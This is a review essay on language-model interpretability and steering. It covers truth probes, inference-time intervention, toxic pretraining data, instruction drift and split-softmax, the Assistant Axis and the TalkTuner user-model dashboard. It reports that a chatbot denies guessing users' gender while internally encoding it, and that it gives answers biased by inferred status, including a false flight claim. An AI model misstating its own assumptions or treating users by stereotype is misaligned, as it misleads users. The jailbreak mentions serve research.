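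Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give some reason to take it seriously. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost all the negated statements as the opposite of what they were, because they had learned something tied to whether a sentence contains "not". Probes separated truth from negation only in the middle layers. Li's team found most of the truth-related information in the early to middle layers of LLaMA-7B, which has the same number of layers.

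Other researchers have tested whether a direction learned on one kind of truth works on another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but not on biology or mathematics, and most pairs of directions were dissimilar. Poulis and colleagues found that probes can fail to transfer even within one subject. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country did little better than chance on claims about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city claims did fairly well.

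*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes and failures. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists. There are also narrower directions, which a probe trained on a single kind tends to pick up.

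Steering along the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. This fits ITI's pattern of large gains on TruthfulQA and small ones elsewhere. Most plausibly, Li and Patel found a direction for resisting popular misconceptions, which overlaps with other kinds of truth but doesn't represent truth in general.

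### Steering against prompting

ITI's loss to few-shot prompting was an early sign of a wider pattern in which prompting outperforms steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two small Gemma models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and failure on any of the three sharply lowered the overall score. Prompting averaged 0.894. Steering with the difference between two averages, which is how ITI gets its direction, scored 0.239, and steering with a probe's weights scored 0.098. Both methods were still excellent at detecting concepts, and slightly better at it than prompting. AxBench did not include ITI itself or any test of truthfulness.

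Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues reached a similar result in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), using ten simple topics such as coffee and yoga. Their probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy but steered poorly, which they attribute partly to spurious correlations in the training examples. Prompting produced more coherent text than any of the interventions.

The gap may narrow with better methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. Sparse autoencoders had done badly on AxBench, but with labelled data to help choose the features, they came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. However, LoRA trailed prompting in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

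Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ITI in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, using one fixed strength per model. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 88% but left Qwen2.5-7B at 52%, so success on one model is a poor predictor of success on another. Because the strength is fixed, ITI also steers answers that were already right and can make them worse. The method in *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adjusts the strength for each answer and beats ITI on TruthfulQA.

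These results favour trying a prompt first if the aim is just to get better answers. ITI still provides causal evidence about a model's internals that a prompt can't, because it changes one known quantity and leaves the input unchanged.

### Teaching a model toxicity in order to remove it

Steering needs a clean direction to push along, and Li next asked what kind of training data produces one. Developers commonly filter toxic text out of the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this filtering can make a model harder to steer away from toxicity, because a model that has rarely seen toxic text may represent toxicity poorly.

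Their argument rests on entanglement. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from informal speech. If the overlap were near zero, the same push would barely move them along the informal speech direction.

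The team used a tiny transformer with only four dimensions to test how the frequency of features in training data affects their entanglement. The data came from three simple random processes with four sequences each, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The researchers made one process rarer than the others and trained ten copies of the network on each mix of data. When the process was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the average of about 0.8. The lowest possible average for 12 features in four dimensions is 0.43, so even the common features overlapped heavily.

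They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice. Probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one. The 25% model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which matters more for ITI because it needs only a few good heads. These results support the entanglement explanation only indirectly, because a probe can be accurate even when the direction it finds overlaps with others.

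The team mainly tested whether toxicity became easier to remove. They applied ITI to 30 heads at three strengths and had the models continue prompts from two benchmarks, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

| Model | Treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
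| 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Clean | weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

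Without steering, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean one. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic on Toxigen (16.25 against 36.30), at nearly the same loss. The benefit began to shrink above 10%.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the 10% model, because the same strength raises its loss more. It is fairer to compare them at similar loss, using medium steering for the 10% model (2.85) and strong steering for the clean model (2.88). The 10% model is then much less toxic on Toxigen, with 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts, with 14.28 against 13.33. The team trained its toxicity probes on Toxigen text, which may help explain the difference between the benchmarks.

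The benefit also appeared with methods other than steering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding 10% toxic data lowered the Toxigen score measured after SFT only from 39.27 to 37.62. The score measured after DPO fell from 38.86 to 27.45, and the Real Toxicity Prompts score fell from 29.67 to 13.02, with almost no change in loss. The DPO result is arguably the paper's strongest evidence, since developers use DPO far more widely than ITI and it doesn't depend on the team's own probes.

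The team also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated jailbreaks, prompts designed to force harmful output. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues write that they give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, but that claim is too strong. The models are tiny by current standards, each data mix had only two training runs, and a single automatic rater judged all the output. The team also picked the 10% model because it did best in these same tests. Besides being more toxic, 4chan differs from ordinary web text in its slang and forum format, which could have contributed to the results. The paper's more modest conclusion, that developers should test what filtering does instead of assuming it helps, is well supported.

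### When filtering makes sense

Li's team set out to extend earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. The evidence in favour of filtering concerns a different kind of data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not fully restore it. Their other abilities did not suffer, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

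The two results are compatible because the aims differ. With toxicity, the goal is to control a style. Nearly everyone knows how to be insulting, and a model needs some understanding of insults to avoid them or to moderate a forum. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, are dangerous in themselves, and an attacker can't extract them from a model that never learned them.

Li's team cites evidence that fine-tuning tends to bypass a model's toxic tendencies without erasing them, and that these tendencies are easy to bring back. The team uses this to argue for giving the model a clear concept of toxicity in the first place. But without steering, the 10% model is more toxic than a model trained on clean data, and anyone who downloads the weights can switch the steering off. Adding toxic data therefore makes more sense for a company that keeps control of its model than for one that releases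 the weights.

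## Keeping chatbots to their instructions and showing how they model users

Prompting often controls a model better than steering does, but a chatbot's prompt has to keep working for a whole conversation. Developers set a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots gradually stop following these instructions over a conversation. They called this instruction drift, or "persona drift" in the paper's first version.

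### Eight rounds of conversation

The test works like this:

1. Give two copies of the same chatbot different system prompts. One copy plays the user, and the other is the agent under test. In one example, the user's prompt asks for lots of joy in every reply, while the agent's prompt is "Always reply in French."
2. Start with a stock question, such as one about celebrity culture, and let the two copies talk for eight rounds.
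3. Go back to each round, replace the user's message with a probe question, and have the agent answer again. The probe question for the French prompt is "What do you do in London as a tourist?"
4. Score each new answer from 0 to 1 with a short Python function. Here, the function runs a language detector and returns the probability that the answer is in French.

The new answers don't become part of the conversation, so the test doesn't affect what it measures. The scores also don't depend on a human or AI judge.

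The team wrote 100 system prompts on subjects such as the agent's character, its language, the format of its answers and facts to remember. They ran 200 conversations on LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with a random pair of prompts. Over the eight rounds, the agent followed its own prompt less and less. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it was never given, presumably because the partner's messages made up a growing share of the text it was continuing. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

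A conversation between two chatbots is an artificial test, because a person who wanted French would probably complain when the agent switched to English, and the complaint would remind the agent of its instruction.

### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that the attention heads were responsible. A head's weights always add up to 1, so the team summed the weights on the system prompt to get the prompt's share of attention, π. They tracked this share in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, a pattern they called attention decay.

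If a head spread its attention evenly, the pattern would be different. A 100-token prompt would get 50% of the attention in a 200-token conversation and 10% in a 1,000-token one, and its share would also fall while the agent was writing.

The team explains the pattern with a geometric argument about a simplified transformer that has only attention heads. They treat each token's vector as an arrow and assume the system prompt's arrows all lie inside a narrow cone. A head combines these arrows using positive weights, so the result stays in the cone. If the model's other operations also keep arrows inside, everything the agent writes stays there, which fits the level stretches. The user's words come from outside the model, so their arrows can point elsewhere and widen the cone. The prompt's original cone then makes up a smaller part of the wider one, which fits the drops.

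The argument makes the pattern plausible but doesn't predict how much attention the prompt will get, because it ignores how tokens are distributed within the cone. Its extreme case, in which the cone fills the whole space, is also far from practice. If the user's tokens were random, this would almost certainly happen after about four tokens per dimension, or roughly 33,000 tokens for LLaMA2-chat-70B, but the LLaMA 2 models have a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

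The link between attention decay and drift is a hypothesis. The team measured the two in models of different sizes and acknowledges having shown only that drift and decay occur together.

### Split-softmax and its rivals

When the prompt gets too little attention, the team's method, split-softmax, can increase its share, π, by raising it to the power *k*, a number between 0 and 1, in every attention head. If π is 0.20 and *k* is 0.5, the new share is the square root of 0.20, or about 0.45. Each prompt token's weight grows by a factor of about 2.2, and the other tokens' weights shrink by about 31%, so that they total 0.55. Smaller shares grow by larger factors. With the same *k*, a share of 0.01 becomes 0.10.

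The team compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One simply repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference:

log *p*′ = log *p*(without) + *α* [log *p*(with) − log *p*(without)]

If the prompt makes a French word twice as likely, setting *α* to 2 makes it about four times as likely.

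All three methods can damage a model's other abilities. The team measured this damage by asking the agent MMLU exam questions during the conversations, and compared the methods at settings that lowered its accuracy by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its instructions as the other two methods did. It matched repetition without using space in the context window, and did better when the team allowed a larger drop in MMLU accuracy.

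The results for individual rounds are less favorable to split-softmax. When the methods lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, guidance worked very well in the first round and then became less effective. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation but fell behind it in the later rounds, when drift is worst. The comparison also used only five system prompts.

The success of split-softmax does not prove that attention decay causes drift, because giving a prompt more weight would probably make a model follow it more closely even if something else had caused the drift.

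### Does fading attention explain drift?

Later work supports part of the hypothesis. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that in the speech model Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention on an instruction to speak slowly fell from 8.6% in the first turn to 0.6% in the fourth. The model also followed such instructions less as the conversation went on.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured a prompt's effect on the activations directly by giving small models two different prompts followed by identical text and tracking how far apart the activations stayed. After *t* tokens, the gap had shrunk roughly in proportion to *t*^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times longer shrinks the gap to about a quarter of its size. When Xiang boosted attention to the prompt to offset its shrinking share, the fading stopped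 or even reversed. The original study lacked this kind of causal evidence.

Xiang disagrees with Li and colleagues about the cause of the decay, attributing it to the growing length of the text rather than the exchange of turns. That is hard to reconcile with the stretches within replies where no decay occurs. Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor measure of information flow, because models often attend heavily to the first token without getting any information from it. The first token usually belongs to the system prompt, so this problem could affect the original measurements.

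### Drift in newer models

Newer models are much better at following simple rules. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited longer answers. On average, the models both answered the question and kept the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so most of the failures were already present at turn 3. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time, and its success rate fell ten percentage points between turns 3 and 12.

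In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule when asked. GPT-4o had shown a similar gap between recalling instructions and applying them in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), where it could usually repeat earlier instructions, 61% of the time perfectly. The gap is compatible with attention decay, since a direct question about a rule may draw attention back to it when an ordinary request doesn't.

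Characters seem harder to maintain than rules. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the whole persona prompt slowed the later decline by 35–38%, while a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. The most effective method used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with that at the start and write a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, but no method stopped it.

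Some of the decline may have come from the conversation moving to topics where symptoms show less. But the specific corrections worked, which suggests that much of the decline was avoidable.

Researchers also disagree about whether drift keeps growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. The difference levelled off within short conversations, and reminders made it settle at a lower level. In the ADHD experiment, by contrast, the decline continued to the last turn. The tasks may explain the different results, because a customer's requests in a shopping conversation keep bringing up the goal, while nothing in a chat about school restates the student's diagnosis.

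Coding agents can work for hours, so their conversations can be much longer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context at 12 points in a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, then asked models unrelated questions after each copied context, such as what their favourite programming language was. Models that normally say they have no preferences sometimes named a favourite. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of the 23 models tested moved at least 0.3 points further from their usual assistant manner than they did after meaningless filler of equal length. Filler dilutes attention too, so length alone can't explain the difference. The shift tended to appear early instead of building up.

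The size of this effect is uncertain. When the team extended the study to 57 sessions, the average scores from five AI judges differed even in the direction of the effect. Models also vary a lot. In tests from September 2026, Opus 5 drifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all.

### The Assistant Axis

The topic of a conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models depart from their default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. Their method extends persona vectors, a 2025 technique that uses a description of a character trait, such as sycophancy, to find an activation direction for it. They had three open models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character to the default assistant.

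In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users shared emotional troubles or pressed them about their self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in a model's position. These models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain the movement. Instruction drift and departures from the default persona may well have different causes.

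Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, is more selective than ITI, which pushes at every token whether or not anything is wrong. If *h* is the activation vector, *v* is the axis and τ is a threshold, capping applies:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If *v* has length 1 and the threshold is 5, a position of 2 along the axis moves up to 5, while a position of 7 stays where it is. Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in the two models where the team tested it, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The study included no frontier models.

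Steering can also push a conversation toward a goal. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small planner that guides each utterance of a frozen language model by supplying two artificial tokens. In simulated social situations such as negotiations, the planner raised Llama-2-7B-chat's score from 3.24 to 3.59, about level with GPT-4's 3.53.

### TalkTuner and the user model

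A chatbot's answers also depend on what it infers about the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the chatbot's internal representation of that person a user model. They built TalkTuner, a chat interface with a dashboard that displays part of the user model and lets people change it. Yida Chen led the project, and Li was one of the paper's twelve authors.

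The team looked for four attributes in LLaMa2Chat-13B: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable set of real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. They then trained two kinds of linear probe:

- **Reading probes** supply the values on the dashboard. The team adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and the probe reads the activations at its last token.
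- **Control probes** use the activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the chatbot answers. To change the user model, TalkTuner adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations in ten layers, much as ITI adds its truthful directions.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
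| Success at changing answers, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Success at changing answers, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The team wrote 30 test questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the user model set to opposite values, such as male and female. The change counted as a success if GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended users, so guessing would score about 50%. The team chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the attribute, so the results don't measure how often the user model affects ordinary answers.

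As with ITI, the best directions for reading a property differed from the best ones for changing it. The team suggests that control probes are better for changing a property because they were trained on activations the chatbot used for many different requests, while reading probes were trained on only one task, naming an attribute.

When the team directly asked the chatbot about the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations, although the reading probe could identify the gender 94% of the time. A chatbot's statement that it makes no assumptions about a user is therefore weak evidence that it makes none.

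The changes sometimes affected facts as well as style. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Probes trained on imaginary users might learn stereotypes that don't fit real people. The team tested this with comments from 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The reading probe was right 85% of the time and the control probe 70%, averaged over men and women. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes mixed gender identity with sexual orientation.

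### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study had eight men and eleven women, so a few unusual conversations could explain that gap. The sample was also narrow, since every participant had a college degree, nearly all were under 35, and 16 were students or researchers.

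The dashboard could explain the chatbot's behaviour even when its model of the user was wrong. One man got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by changing an attribute and asking again. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male, and one woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile. Another participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered his socioeconomic status setting. These are individual observations, but they include biases the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

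Seven participants worried about privacy, and some feared that companies would use the inferences for targeted advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One participant said that if the user model was always there, she would rather be able to see and adjust it. Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when its picture of them was correct. This is a risk because a chatbot can be right about someone's age and still give them bad advice.

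Three participants noticed that the chatbot's model of them kept changing and lost information they had given at the start. Chen and colleagues connect this to instruction drift. Users can counter it by pinning an attribute on the dashboard, which makes TalkTuner apply that attribute to every reply without adding personal details to the conversation.
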